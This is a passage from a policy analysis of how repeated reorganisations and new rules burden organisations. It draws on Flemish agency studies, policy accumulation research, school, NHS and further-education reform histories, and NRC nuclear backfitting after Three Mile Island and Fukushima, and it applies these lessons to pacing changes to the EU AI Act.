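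Verlinden also uses the psychologist Stevan Hobfoll's theory of conservation of resources, which holds that people cope with change by spending time, energy and support from colleagues, and that they protect what is left when these run low. The two theories could lead to different advice, because early guidance and a clear end date should help people who become rigid from uncertainty, while exhausted people will benefit less from guidance and need more time or more colleagues. The study of initiative fits the exhaustion explanation better, since people with few past changes responded to new ones by doing more.

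### Whether stress changes how much change people see

Several of these studies rely on employees to report how much change they have experienced. Verlinden, Wynen and colleagues (2025), in *Spiraling Out of Control?*, asked whether stressed people perceive more change. They took hair samples from 43 employees of five small Flemish municipalities at three points over nine months. Hair absorbs the stress hormone cortisol as it grows, so a few centimetres record roughly the last three months. Each time, the employees also reported which of eight kinds of change they had experienced, such as a new supervisor, a new process or downsizing.

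In Verlinden's thesis, people reported more changes in the period after their cortisol had been higher. A doubling of cortisol went with roughly 0.2 more reported changes, compared with an average of about 2.6. The evidence is thin. The result is significant only at the 10% level in the simpler of the two models, though it reaches the 5% level in the one designed for counts. The laboratory also found no measurable cortisol in more than half of the samples.

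Verlinden argues that the stress must have come first, because it showed up in the hair before the reported changes took place. But employees usually hear about a reorganisation in advance. If a municipality announces a restructuring in spring and carries it out in summer, its staff will be stressed in spring and report more changes in summer, even if they perceive everything accurately. Comparing each person with themselves over time removes fixed differences between people and workplaces, but it doesn't remove this effect of advance notice.

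If the finding is right, it makes some of the group's other results harder to interpret. In the study of initiative, some people may have reported a great deal of past change because they were stressed, and the stress may also be why they didn't respond to new changes. The Australian result has the same weakness. The Flemish and Norwegian studies that took reform histories from official databases avoid this problem, but they can't follow individuals from year to year.

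### Reorganisations and rules

Governments may also reform an agency because it is already rigid, in which case rigidity caused the reforms. Wynen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2017 study, which measured culture only once. They argue that many Flemish reforms had other causes, such as a government-wide programme between 2003 and 2006 and the transfer of powers from the Belgian state to the regions. This weakens the objection, but a government choosing which agencies to merge or split within such a programme may still pick the troubled ones first. The absenteeism study handles the problem better because its five years of data can show how absence developed in bodies with different histories.

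A more basic difficulty is that these studies measure reorganisation rather than new rules. The Antwerp databases record mergers, splits and changes of legal status. *The Effect of Organizational Changes on the Psychosocial Work Environment* (Fløvik, Knardahl and Christensen, 2019) surveyed employees twice, two years apart, about restructuring, downsizing, layoffs, partial closure and partial outsourcing. All of these can take away someone's job or colleagues, whereas a new duty to document an AI system mostly creates work and may even make the compliance department more important.

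The closest thing to a new rule in the Antwerp index is a new task, which the researchers gave a strength of 2. They didn't report its effect separately, so nobody can tell from the index whether new tasks alone do any harm. The theory's points about unclear roles and lack of time probably apply to rule changes, but those about fear for one's position apply less well, except when a rule threatens a company's main product.

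Some change is also good for organisations. Wynen and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Brown and Eisenhardt that compared more and less successful innovators among private companies. The successful ones gave their staff a lot of freedom and started new projects at a steady rhythm. These changes came from inside the companies, while the Flemish reforms came from politicians at irregular times.

Companies can't choose when a legislature changes the law, but the legislature can make its changes on a regular schedule. A fixed revision date every two years would let companies plan ahead, though it wouldn't give them the control over timing that the companies Brown and Eisenhardt studied had. It is an open question whether a regular schedule helps companies that don't control it, and the answer would matter for any system of scheduled maintenance.

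### Policy accumulation

Each reorganisation of an agency replaces some of its existing structure, but new rules mostly add to those already in force. The political scientists Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach, with several co-authors, call this growth policy accumulation and study its effect on the authorities that have to apply the rules.

*Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (Adam, Hurka, Knill and Steinebach, 2019) attributes growing rulebooks to democracy working as it should. Voters and interest groups ask politicians to deal with a problem, and politicians respond with a new measure. These measures often reflect real progress, such as cleaner air or better protection against poverty. But as they accumulate, the rulebook becomes too complicated for public debate, authorities fall behind in applying it, and researchers find it harder to tell which measures are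 working.

To measure accumulation, the researchers draw a grid for each policy field, with policy targets, such as a particular pollutant, on one side and the instruments a government can use, such as bans, taxes and permits, on the other. A country fills a cell when it applies an instrument to a target, and the size of its portfolio is the share of cells it has filled.

A hypothetical grid for AI might have five targets, including hiring software and deepfakes, and four instruments, including bans and compulsory audits. A country that has filled six of the twenty cells scores 30%. If it introduces compulsory audits for hiring software, the score rises to 35%. If it then completely rewrites the audit rules, the score stays at 35%.

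The grid therefore measures growth but not revision, while the Antwerp index measures upheaval in an organisation whether or not its workload grows. A legislature that keeps rewriting one law can exhaust companies without adding to the grid. It can also overload its regulators by adding a modest new law every few years, even if it never changes the old ones and the reforms never overlap.

*Policy Growth, Implementation Capacities, and the Effect on Policy Performance* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues, 2024) compares the size of environmental policy portfolios in wealthy democracies with the capacity of the administrations that implement them, and calls the difference the burden-capacity gap. For example, if a country's portfolio triples while its capacity grows by half, each official has twice as much to implement as before. The gap widened over more than four decades, and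 a wider gap was associated with worse environmental performance.

A comparison between countries can't establish the cause. A government that underfunds its environmental agencies may also be lenient with polluters in other ways, and pollution depends on a country's industry as well as its laws. The grid also counts every cell equally, although a permit scheme may need hundreds of inspectors and a ban very few. The direction of the result is believable, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers for AI.

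The worked example leaves out part of the effect of policy accumulation. It gives each change a one-time cost *K* and no later cost except ageing, but a new rule also needs people to supervise it for as long as it stays in force. Suppose each new rule needs two more inspectors and a legislature adds one rule every four years. After twenty years the authority needs ten more inspectors. If the legislature waits eight years between rules, the need grows half as fast but doesn't stop. Longer intervals help organisations absorb each change, but the workload per inspector keeps growing unless the legislature hires more staff or removes old rules. This favours an occasional overhaul, since replacing four overlapping rules with one may be worth the disruption even if each of the four still fits.

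### Policy triage

An authority with more rules than it can apply has to neglect some of them. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2024), in *How Policy Growth Affects Policy Implementation*, use the term "policy triage" for decisions to prioritize some implementation tasks at the expense of others.

Overload doesn't affect all authorities equally, and Knill and colleagues suggest three reasons. Politicians are more likely to overburden an authority if they can blame it when things go wrong. An authority is better protected if it can get extra money or staff, for example through direct access to the ministry that funds it. And at some authorities, committed staff make up for a shortage by working longer hours or organising the work better. Two offices with the same number of rules and employees can therefore neglect very different amounts of work.

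These reasons suggest that national authorities enforcing the AI Act seem more exposed to overload than the AI Office. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which proposes the rules and would find it hard to blame anyone else for its own office's failures. National authorities apply rules that EU institutions wrote, with staff that national governments pay for, so each level of government can blame the other. Only eight countries had told the Commission of a single contact point by March 2026, which fits this explanation, though the others may have been slow for other reasons.

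An overloaded office decides which tasks to neglect based partly on what others can notice. If a law sets a deadline for answering applications but none for inspections, the office will probably cut inspections first, because applicants complain about late answers but hardly anyone complains about an inspection that never took place. AI authorities would then handle registrations and formal complaints on time but check few systems in use, which is where a poor fit between the rules and the technology would show up.

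Neglect also makes it harder to decide whether to repair a rule or replace it. Legislators who see no improvement after three years may conclude that the rule is badly designed when hardly anyone has enforced it. If they respond with a new rule, they add to the workload that caused the neglect. Before an overhaul, a legislature needs to find out which parts of the old rule its authorities applied, but the authorities have little reason to disclose which parts they neglected.

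## Repair and replacement in schools, health care and further education

For decades, American school boards and British ministers, like some legislators, have replaced rules without finding out whether anybody applied them. Political scientists and historians have recorded what became of these reforms. Their case histories can't quantify the harm, as the Antwerp studies tried to, but they follow individual reforms from launch to replacement.

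### American city schools

In 1995 the political scientist Frederick Hess conducted 325 interviews in 57 urban American school districts and asked what had become of recent reforms. He writes in Education Next's *Beware of Superintendents Who Push for Too Much Reform* that the average district had launched 13 major reforms in three years, or one every twelve weeks.

Hess (1998), in *Spinning Wheels*, attributes repeated school reform to superintendents' incentives. Superintendents usually stay for three years or less, too short a time to improve pupils' results much. Boards and local newspapers therefore judge them by how hard they seem to be working, and a new programme is visible evidence of effort. Their successors get little credit for finishing inherited programmes, so they launch new ones. Closing old programmes provokes opposition, so most remain, and teachers end up working under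 several reforms at once. Experienced teachers learn to ignore the latest reform in their own classrooms and wait for it to pass.

In a review of the book for the New York magazine City Limits, the former teacher Billy Tashman describes a typical case. One head of the city's schools had a 284-member committee spend a year writing a 211-page curriculum guide and sent a copy to every teacher, but the next head dropped it. In Hull, Massachusetts, a new superintendent launched many ideas in 18 months, which won awards but overwhelmed the teachers. The superintendent then left for a bigger district, with much of the work unfinished.

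Few of these 13 reforms were overhauls. Hess found that policymakers preferred popular measures that caused little disruption and little real change. The districts did the work of starting each reform but rarely got as far as refining it. *Spinning Wheels* is therefore better evidence about overlapping reforms than about overhauls.

*Tinkering toward Utopia* (1995), by the historians David Tyack and Larry Cuban, covers a century of school reform. Tyack told an audience at Harvard that attempts to reinvent education from scratch "almost always fall flat on their faces", according to Harvard Ed. Magazine's *Tinkering Toward Utopia* (2004). New reforms were added on top of old ones, and the same proposals kept coming back. Reformers have alternated between calling for central and local control of schools, and between calling for pupil-led and teacher-led teaching. Cuban points out in *Reforming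 Again, Again, and Again* (2021) that teachers kept lecturing from the front of the classroom despite determined efforts to change this.

Reforms that survived were often reduced versions of the originals. Early supporters of the kindergarten wanted it to cure the social ills of cities, and its teachers visited children's families at home. When public school systems took over kindergartens, home visits were among the first things they cut, according to the book extracts in Education Next's *What We've Forgotten About School Reform*.

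Other reforms succeeded so completely that people forgot they had been reforms. Holland (2015), in *Reflecting on Tinkering Toward Utopia*, quotes the historians' examples of indoor plumbing, central heating and blackboards. Anyone who estimates the failure rate today will miss successes like these and so overestimate it.

Leaders also changed faster than reforms could mature. Education Week (1995) reported on a study of six southern states after a 1983 national report set off a wave of school reform. All but two of the 36 top education posts had changed hands, and the researchers concluded that the states had tried too many short-lived reforms. A commentary in Education Week (2007) estimated that a district needs seven to ten years of steady attention before its improvements last. At the pace Hess measured, a district would launch 30 to 43 more reforms in that time.

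### The English National Health Service

The National Health Service (NHS) pays for most health care in England out of taxes. Local public bodies plan care for their area and buy it from hospitals and other providers, and ministers have replaced these bodies repeatedly. Primary care trusts covered the whole country from 2002. Ministers merged them into about half as many in 2006 and replaced them in 2013 with groups led by family doctors. Integrated care boards took over in 2022. These changes came four, seven and nine years apart. In March 2025, less than three years after the boards started work, the government told them to halve their running costs. It also announced that it would abolish NHS England, the national body above them, which dated from the 2013 reorganisation.

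Few people in the NHS had asked for the 2013 overhaul, and in 2015 the King's Fund, a health think tank, judged that it had been distracting and damaging. The 2022 law formally replaced the institutions, but much of the adjustment had already happened, because hospitals, doctors and local councils had been cooperating in informal regional partnerships since 2016. The law largely gave those partnerships legal powers. Throughout both changes, the NHS kept its tax funding and its principle of free treatment, and patients went on seeing the same doctors in the same hospitals.

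By 2001 scholars had a word for this, "redisorganisation". Pollitt (2007), in *New Labour's re-disorganization*, found that it was widespread in British public services and acute in the NHS. He attributes it to how easily British governments can reorganise. The government is usually one party with a parliamentary majority, and few laws stand in its way. A growing community of professionals with a managerial outlook also encourages politicians to act fast.

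The British problem is the reverse of the one in Callander and Martin's model, where two sides have to agree before anyone can repair a policy. EU law is closer to the model, since the AI Act can't change without the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. The Commission's guidance and templates are closer to the British case, because the Commission can issue and revise them largely by itself.

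### English further education

Further education means the colleges and training providers that teach people over 16 outside schools and universities, mostly in vocational subjects. In *All Change*, a 2017 report for the London think tank the Institute for Government, Norris and Adam counted 28 major laws on further education since the early 1980s, roughly one every 13 months. Six departments and 48 secretaries of state had some responsibility for it over the same period.

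Norris and Adam also write that no organisation in the sector survived for more than a decade, but the dates in their own timeline show that some of the main bodies did.

| Body | Main task | Years | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manpower Services Commission | National training schemes | 1973–87 | 14 years |
| Training Commission | National training schemes | 1988 | Under a year |
| Training Agency | National training schemes | 1988–90 | 2 years |
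| Training and Enterprise Councils | Local training, led by employers | 1990–2000 | 10 years |
| Further Education Funding Council | Funding colleges | 1992–2000 | 8 years |
| Qualifications and Curriculum Development Agency | Curriculum and qualifications | 1997–2011 | 14 years |
| Learning and Skills Council | Planning and funding colleges and training | 2000–10 | 10 years |
| Quality Improvement Agency | Helping colleges improve | 2006–08 | 2 years |

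In the mid-2000s the Learning and Skills Council developed a new way of measuring how well colleges performed, which might have raised quality. The council existed for a decade, but that was too short, because ministers were abolishing it by the time it was ready to use the measure widely. Anyone evaluating the measure in 2010 would have had years of preparation to examine but hardly any results. A fixed review after, say, five years has the same weakness if most of those years go into building the system.

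Some changes also conflicted. The council was supposed to plan courses centrally, but in 2001 the government launched Individual Learning Accounts, which gave students money to choose courses for themselves. Colleges had to prepare for both. Vocational qualifications changed often too, with new schemes in 1992, 2000, 2005, 2008 and 2014, as the timeline shows. An employer reading a 30-year-old's application in 2014 therefore had to know what several defunct certificates had been worth.

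The aims of further education policy changed much less than the bodies responsible for them. Governments of both main parties wanted colleges to respond to employers, train people for growing industries and take more decisions locally, although they largely failed to achieve the last of these. To explain the upheaval, Norris and Adam therefore point to ministers who could change the system without asking unions or employers and who faced little press scrutiny, rather than to ideology. Officials also had trouble finding out what their predecessors had tried. Norris and Adam put the direct cost of a new government department at £15 million or more in its first year, and some, such as the Department of Energy and Climate Change, lasted only eight years.

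The 2017 report recommends replacing radical overhauls with a managed process of learning and adaptation, which is in effect maintenance. The formal case for repair supports this approach, but further education can't confirm it, because no government left the sector alone long enough to try it. The Public Policy Design blog's *Back to the future* (2022), written for British civil servants, cited the report's figures as a warning about losing touch with past policy. The government opened the Institute for Apprenticeships in the year of the report, then closed it in 2025 and moved its work to a new agency, Skills England.

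### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studies what happened to major American reforms after Congress enacted them. He finds that the coalition that passed a reform usually breaks up, while the groups that lost from it stay organised and press for exceptions. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but Congress then spent years adding new ones. A 1996 farm law was meant to wean farmers off subsidies, but within a few years Congress was paying them again.

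Airline deregulation has lasted since 1978, when Congress ended federal control of fares and routes. Congress later closed the agency that had set them, airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and new competitors entered the market. Hardly anyone with influence wanted to restore the old system, because that would have meant recreating the agency and undoing years of private investment.

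Cuban thinks school reforms stick when they fit existing structures, are easy to monitor and have the support of a constituency. *Why Reform Sometimes Succeeds* (Cohen and Mehta, 2017) found that successful system-wide reforms solved problems that teachers thought they had, matched prevailing values, won public support and came with the necessary infrastructure. More ambitious changes to teaching often failed across the system but survived in a protected niche, such as a group of specialised schools. School reforms therefore lasted by fitting into the existing structure, whereas airline deregulation lasted after destroying it. In both cases, a group of people had adapted to the reform and would lose something if it went away.

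Companies come to defend a rule once they have built procedures, software and careers around it, which takes time. If a legislature replaces its rules every two or three years, companies have no reason to invest in them, and each new rule starts with no more support than the last. The same attachment makes a bad rule hard to remove once it has lasted ten years.

The political scientist Suzanne Mettler studied the opposite failure, in which a law stays in force but nobody maintains it. *The Policyscape and the Challenges of Contemporary Politics to Policy Maintenance* (2016) argues that polarised legislatures neglect the regular upkeep that existing policies need. One of Mettler's main subjects is federal aid for American college students, which covered a shrinking share of their costs as tuition rose. Inadequate upkeep was enough to cause this without Congress voting for a cut.

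The No Child Left Behind Act, which became US law in 2002, required states to bring every pupil up to a proficient level in reading and mathematics by 2014. Congress was due to revise the law in 2007 but didn't replace it until the end of 2015. By then the target was plainly out of reach, and the Department of Education had excused more than 40 states from it on condition that they adopt other reforms, including new systems for evaluating teachers.

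Hess (2017), in *Lessons Learned in School Reform*, counts those teacher evaluation systems among the disappointments of the period, because they produced a lot of paperwork and no evidence that schools judged more teachers effective or ineffective than before. Leaving the rules alone for eight years therefore didn't give schools stability. The rules fit increasingly badly until officials improvised exemptions, which brought rule changes of their own.

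### Does overhaul cause failure?

As with the Flemish agencies, reformers may have picked institutions that were already in difficulty, and some of the cases deal with this problem better than others. Hess interviewed people only in urban districts, where poverty could explain both the poor results and the pressure for reform. Cuban, speaking at Harvard alongside Tyack, complained that policymakers ignored the poverty of most urban and rural schools. In England, ministers reorganised local NHS bodies everywhere at about the same time, so there was no unchanged region to compare them with.

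Further education offers better evidence that upheaval isn't just a response to failure, because ministers seem to have reformed it mainly when reform was easy. But Norris and Adam measured the number of changes and some of their costs, not what students learned, so they can't show how much better a stable system would have done. In a personal essay for the report, a former Downing Street adviser writes that constant change creates a mess, which then needs another change to fix it.

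The School Improvement Grants provide a stricter test. This $7 billion federal programme of the Obama years required the worst American schools to make drastic changes, such as replacing the principal. Federal evaluators compared schools that narrowly qualified with schools that narrowly missed out, which largely removes the bias from choosing failing schools, and found no significant effect on learning. This is evidence against imposing overhaul from above as a remedy. The evaluation covered only one programme, so we can't learn from it whether repeating an overhaul makes things worse.

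Some overhauls have apparently worked. The school board in Denver, Colorado, embraced charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves, and encouraged the successful ones to open more schools. It then gave some ordinary schools similar freedoms. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Reinventing America's Schools* (2024), Denver had the lowest academic growth of Colorado's 20 largest cities when this started and the highest by 2012. The institute favours charter schools, and the rise could have had other causes, such as changes in who lived in the city. Still, it suggests that overhaul doesn't always fail. Denver also kept going in the same direction and expanded what seemed to work, which Hess's superintendents rarely did.

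Counting projects can also hide an overhaul that takes decades. In Education Week (2008), Charles Kerchner, who studied the history of Los Angeles schools, thinks that while single projects came and went, the whole institution was abandoning ideas from the early twentieth century and trying out new ones. He rejects the view that the reforms were activity without progress. If he is right, some of the failed projects were steps in a slow replacement. This is a generous reading, and it would be hard to disprove, because any abandoned reform could count as a step towards something.

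The evidence against stacking reforms on top of unfinished ones is therefore better than the evidence against overhaul itself. How long a reform needs before the next one depends partly on what people have to do to carry it out. Hess argues that policy can make people do things but can't make them do them well, so it works best for simple instructions, such as how many days a school must open. A governor who wants new teachers to have good mentors can require a mentor for each of them, then weekly meetings, then a record of 11 topics covered, and the mentors may still treat it all as busywork. A duty to publish a summary of training data is like setting the length of the school year, while a duty to test a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities is more like requiring good mentoring. If companies comply with the first within a year, legislators shouldn't expect the second to settle in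 as fast.

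## Nuclear safety rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Engineers at a nuclear power plant have to comply with each new safety rule, which leaves them less time for the rest of the plant. In 1981, American regulators concluded that their own rules might be making plants less safe for this reason.

The rules followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and interrupted the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's fuel melted.

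### The action plan and the 1981 survey

Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, issued orders and bulletins. A few months later it added about thirty short-term requirements, which operating plants had to meet in stages up to January 1981. Meanwhile, congressional committees, a presidential commission and several groups within the NRC produced more than a thousand recommendations. According to *NRC Lessons Learned from Three Mile Island* (Mattson, 1980), NRC staff condensed these into an action plan of about 175 items. The items ranged from operator training and emergency planning to the NRC's own organisation.

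Staff included items mainly because the principal investigations had called for them, then used each item's likely effect on risk to decide how urgent it was. An item of little value could therefore stay in the plan and add to the work. Mattson, who headed an NRC safety division, recognised that some safety measures might make plants less safe unless engineers studied them first, and that utilities needed a realistic amount of time to design, install and test new equipment. The plan therefore postponed some changes. The NRC issued no new licences for almost a year so that its staff could concentrate on the accident.

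In 1981 senior NRC managers asked utilities how they were coping with the agency's demands. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the effort in *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985). GAO reported that NRC office and division directors met their counterparts at 12 utilities and also drew on their own experience of the agency. The NRC published the results as NUREG-0839, a survey of utility staff from both head offices and plants. The staff complained that the agency's demands were using up their companies' resources, hurting staff performance, disrupting plans and schedules, and making their organisations less effective.

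The managers concluded that the pace and nature of regulatory actions had "created a potential safety problem" of unknown extent. They told the commissioners who run the NRC to bring new requirements under control promptly.

All the informants worked for regulated companies, which pay for new requirements and so have a reason to call them dangerous as well as expensive. The agency managers' own experience was a partial check on this, since an agency gains little by reporting that its own work may be a hazard. The survey is good evidence that experienced people at both the companies and the agency were worried. But it is weak evidence about how much harm the pace of change did, because a survey of opinions can't show whether plants with more changes had more accidents or near misses.

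### How new requirements went wrong

GAO's auditors looked at individual changes, which gives a better idea of what the utilities were complaining about. In September 1979 the NRC told every plant to have an emergency centre, where officials could coordinate their response to an accident, ready by January 1981. In January 1980 it said that the centre should be within a mile of the plant, but in November it changed the distance to more than five miles. Two utilities had already finished their buildings and had to reinforce them against radiation, at an expected cost of $2 million to $3 million per plant. Utilities that had waited avoided this expense. Overlapping changes like these waste money and discourage companies from preparing early.

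In 1980 the NRC also gave utilities until January 1982 to install instruments that measured the water level inside certain reactors, before anyone knew whether reliable ones were feasible. Two utilities met the deadline, and the NRC rejected one of their systems. By the end of 1983, 21 of the 53 reactors had the instruments and none were using them. Leaks from the new equipment shut one plant for ten days. Utilities doubted that the readings would help operators in an accident, but the NRC's executive director reviewed the question in 1982 and still expected substantial safety benefits. If that was right, the NRC had good reason to require the instruments but set the deadline too early.

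The clearest case of a rule that reduced safety was an engineering mistake, which spacing the rules further apart would not have corrected. Nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power the cooling system if other electricity fails. From 1977, NRC guidelines called for tests in which the generators reached full power within ten seconds, which GAO compares to starting a car and immediately driving at highway speed. If a generator failed too often, the utility had to test it more often, eventually every three days, so the least reliable generators got the most wear. An NRC technical committee concluded in 1983 that the overall effect was to "degrade safety".

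Required changes had also been accumulating since before the accident. Utilities with 35 of the older plants reported spending about $2 billion on changes the NRC had required up to 1982, and only about a quarter of that was for changes prompted by Three Mile Island. They expected to spend another $1.2 billion to finish the changes already ordered. Refuelling shutdowns that once took four to six weeks now routinely took three or four months, because plants installed new equipment during them. Plant staffs had doubled or tripled since the accident. These are the companies' figures. The NRC's executive director, Dircks (1982), in *Information on Extent and Cost of Backfitting*, knew of no NRC survey of the costs to compare them with.

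The regulator was overloaded too. Nichols and Wildavsky's 1987 article *Nuclear Power Regulation*, based partly on interviews with NRC staff, reports that the agency admitted to completing only about 30% of its required inspections. One official had been responsible for inspecting two construction sites with 7,500 workers between them and could not have checked even 1% of the work. The extra work after Three Mile Island took inspectors away from routine visits, a case of policy triage. Nichols and Wildavsky think this may have contributed to a leak at the Indian Point plant in New York in 1982.

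Nichols and Wildavsky also argue that safety devices can interfere with one another. To meet new earthquake standards, plants added so many supports to their pipes that inspectors had trouble reaching the pipes. This is partly a problem of sequence, since a requirement that is easy to meet at the design stage can be very hard to meet once the plant is built. Wildavsky was a well-known critic of precautionary regulation, but some of these examples also appear in GAO's report.

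### Rules for changing existing plants

A backfit is a change that regulators require of a plant already built or under construction, the opposite of grandfathering. A 1970 regulation allowed the NRC to order one if it would provide "substantial additional protection", but for years the agency didn't use the regulation. Instead, its staff reviewed each new plant against the latest guidance, although the utility had designed the plant years earlier under older guidance. The staff asked whether the utility had considered a further measure, and the utility usually installed it because keeping a finished plant idle cost more.

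In late 1981, after the survey, the NRC set up a committee of senior officials to review any new requirement that applied to many plants. Staff had to estimate how much each proposal would reduce risk, what it would cost and how it ranked against other work at the same plants. By the end of 1984 the committee had considered 103 proposals and made recommendations on 74. It approved 12 unchanged and 55 after revisions, and rejected 7. One proposal would have made utilities repeat inspections of pipe supports, because the staff who wrote it did not know the NRC had already required them.

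Of the NRC's tools, the "living schedule" came closest to matching the pace of new requirements to what each plant's staff could absorb. In 1983 the NRC agreed one with the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. It combined the NRC's requirements and the plant's own maintenance in a single five-year plan. The plan assumed a constant number of staff, so a new task had to displace or postpone an old one. The two sides revised such schedules every six months.

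GAO's main criticism was that NRC staff went around the new controls. The agency had a lighter procedure for changes at a single plant. GAO examined 25 changes made under it and found that about a third applied to plants at several sites and should have gone to the committee. Only 6 had a statement of their safety benefits. Staff informally imposed one requirement on a plant after the committee had rejected it twice. NRC auditors studied 22 such changes and found that utilities, not the staff, had first identified each one as a backfit. Utilities could appeal, but the NRC estimated that an appeal could cost up to $100,000.

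The staff, however, argued that they were applying the best current data, not imposing a new rule, when they asked builders of six plants to use newer estimates of extreme rainfall. For a plant in South Carolina, the estimate rose from 11 inches an hour to 19. Three of the six stood next to older plants that would get the same rain but didn't have to meet the new estimate. A strict limit on backfits gives companies stability, but it also leaves plants built before the science changed with designs based on outdated estimates.

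In October 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule on backfits. It counted a new staff interpretation as a backfit and required a designated official to approve each backfit based on a written analysis showing a substantial increase in protection. GAO welcomed the rule but thought it was too early to tell whether staff would follow it. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC consider costs even when deciding the minimum level of safety. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with an exception for measures needed to ensure adequate protection.

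### Later surveys of the industry

The NRC repeated its survey in 1989. *NRC Senior Management Survey of the Impact of NRC Activities* (Taylor, 1989) describes a plan for about five senior managers to visit 15 utilities and talk to everyone from executives to reactor operators. The list of topics already included complaints, such as a perception that the NRC and the industry's own safety institute were competing to be tough, which made the managers more likely to hear those complaints. The NRC partly corrected for this by also questioning its own staff and sending a questionnaire to every nuclear utility.

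The managers visited 13 utilities. The draft report, NRC's *Industry perceptions of the impact of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describes companies that gave in to requests because they feared poor ratings in the agency's performance assessments. The new backfitting rule could do little about this because it restricts what the NRC can demand, not what a company volunteers to do under pressure. According to *Improvement in the NRC regulatory programs*, the agency had changed its organisation and practices after the 1981 survey, but the cumulative effect of its requirements still needed attention. Nine years later, in feedback to the NRC (1998), several companies complained that inspectors cared more about compliance than the issues that mattered most for safety.

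### Cumulative effects and Fukushima

In January 2010 the commissioners asked their staff whether the timetable for a new rule on emergency preparedness should depend on the other rules that plants were already carrying out. This led to a formal process for what the NRC calls the cumulative effects of regulation. *Implementation of the Cumulative Effects of Regulation Process Changes* (Borchardt, 2012) defines these as the challenges that companies and state agencies face when they must carry out several complex requirements with limited time and resources, including experts. According to the definition, this "can potentially distract licensee or entity staff from executing other primary duties" that keep a plant safe, which made the survey's main finding part of official procedure thirty years later.

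| Stage | What NRC staff do |
|---|---|
| Before drafting a rule | Ask companies and the public about the problem and likely difficulties in carrying out a rule |
| Proposed rule | Publish draft guidance with it, and ask which other duties, including those from other agencies, overlap with it |
| Before the final rule | Show the near-final text and guidance at a public meeting about compliance dates |
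| Final rule | Publish the final guidance at the same time |
| Every year | Rank all current and planned rulemakings together |

If the guidance is late, staff must also ask for more time for the rule. By contrast, the European Commission published its template for training-data summaries more than a year after the AI Act. The public meeting delays a final rule by about a month, and staff can skip it when the dates are simple or nobody has raised a problem.

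The ranking is a weaker tool, meant mainly for preparing budgets. It scores each rulemaking on its contribution to the NRC's safety and security goals, its contribution to the agency's organisational goals, interest from Congress and other government bodies, and interest from the public and industry. Staff declined to rank rules by calculated risk because they rarely have good risk figures at such an early stage. They also declined to calculate the total burden on companies because no accepted method could turn that total into a compliance date.

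Industry representatives suggested dealing with an overload by delaying the rule, setting different dates for different plants, or relaxing enforcement. NRC staff were reluctant to relax enforcement, and Borchardt writes that safety and security always take priority over workload. Workload can therefore affect the date of a rule needed for safety, but it is not a reason to drop the rule.

The process didn't cover administrative rules, rules that approve standard reactor designs, or rules that adopt technical standards written by professional bodies, and it didn't routinely apply to orders, letters to all plants or inspections. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2013), Commissioner Svinicki cited an industry count in which formal rulemakings made up less than 20% of the NRC's general regulatory actions in 2012. Svinicki also doubted that the agency should exclude technical standards,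 because some take a lot of work for little gain in safety and could easily wait. Commissioner Magwood approved the new steps but thought they didn't solve the problem of many requirements arriving together.

The response to Fukushima shows how much these exclusions matter. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC's task force made 12 main recommendations that July, far fewer than after Three Mile Island. Staff sorted them into three tiers, partly by whether the NRC and the industry had enough qualified people to start work. In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to obtain backup equipment for a long loss of power, and required them by letter to reassess their earthquake and flood risks. It didn't make the main order a permanent rule until 2019. This sorting was an attempt at pacing, but it took place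 largely outside the new process, which didn't routinely cover orders or letters. Companies told Borchardt's staff that answering letters of this kind often took more work than a new rule.

All five commissioners approved the process in March 2013. They wanted a report on the results within two years, and case studies comparing the NRC's cost estimates with what companies had actually spent (Vietti-Cook 2013, *Staff Requirements*). That September, industry representatives presented early figures at a public meeting, covering fire protection at five reactors, security at 12 sites and limits on working hours at two companies (Inverso 2013, *Summary of September 19, 2013, Public Meeting on Cumulative Effects of Regulation*). A representative of the utility Entergy said that estimates and actual costs differed by orders of magnitude.

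If a change costs ten times the estimate, the gap before the next change should be about three times as long, by the formula in the worked example. But the case studies covered volunteers who didn't all count costs in the same way, and an NRC representative suspected that some fire protection costs appeared twice.

At the same meeting, an NRC official warned that earthquakes, floods and other outside events probably account for most of the risk at nuclear plants, but that nobody can calculate this risk well. If the agency ranked its work by calculated risk alone, it would postpone preparations for accidents like Fukushima. A member of the campaign group Citizens Oversight objected that neither the NRC nor the industry spoke up for safety, and that the agency turned to costs and benefits too soon. The NRC and the industry both replied that safety came first. Nearly everyone on the attendance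 list worked for the industry, its advisers or a government, which supports part of the complaint.

### Safety problems left open

Unfinished safety work piled up, as one would expect if companies had more of it than they could handle. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, reports that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained undone across at least 62 plants. Some concerned issues that the NRC had declared resolved in 1978. Operators said they had completed another 389 improvements, but the NRC hadn't checked them.

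POGO blames this on a regulator that had given up its responsibilities. It cites water hammer, a violent pressure surge that can burst pipes. The NRC identified the problem in 1978 and closed the issue in 1984 without requiring operating plants to do anything, which reduced the workload on paper but not the hazard. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee later recorded five such events, one of them in March 1996.

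POGO campaigns for stricter oversight, so it has as much reason to stress neglect as the utilities have to stress overload. Both accounts can be true, because more important repairs may have waited while utilities rebuilt emergency centres and fitted instruments that nobody used. The unchecked improvements outnumber the undone ones by five to one, which suggests that a shortage of NRC inspectors was at least part of the problem. Spacing out new rules doesn't clear a backlog like this. The agency also needs staff to confirm that plants have finished the old work, and a reason not to close difficult issues early.

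### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

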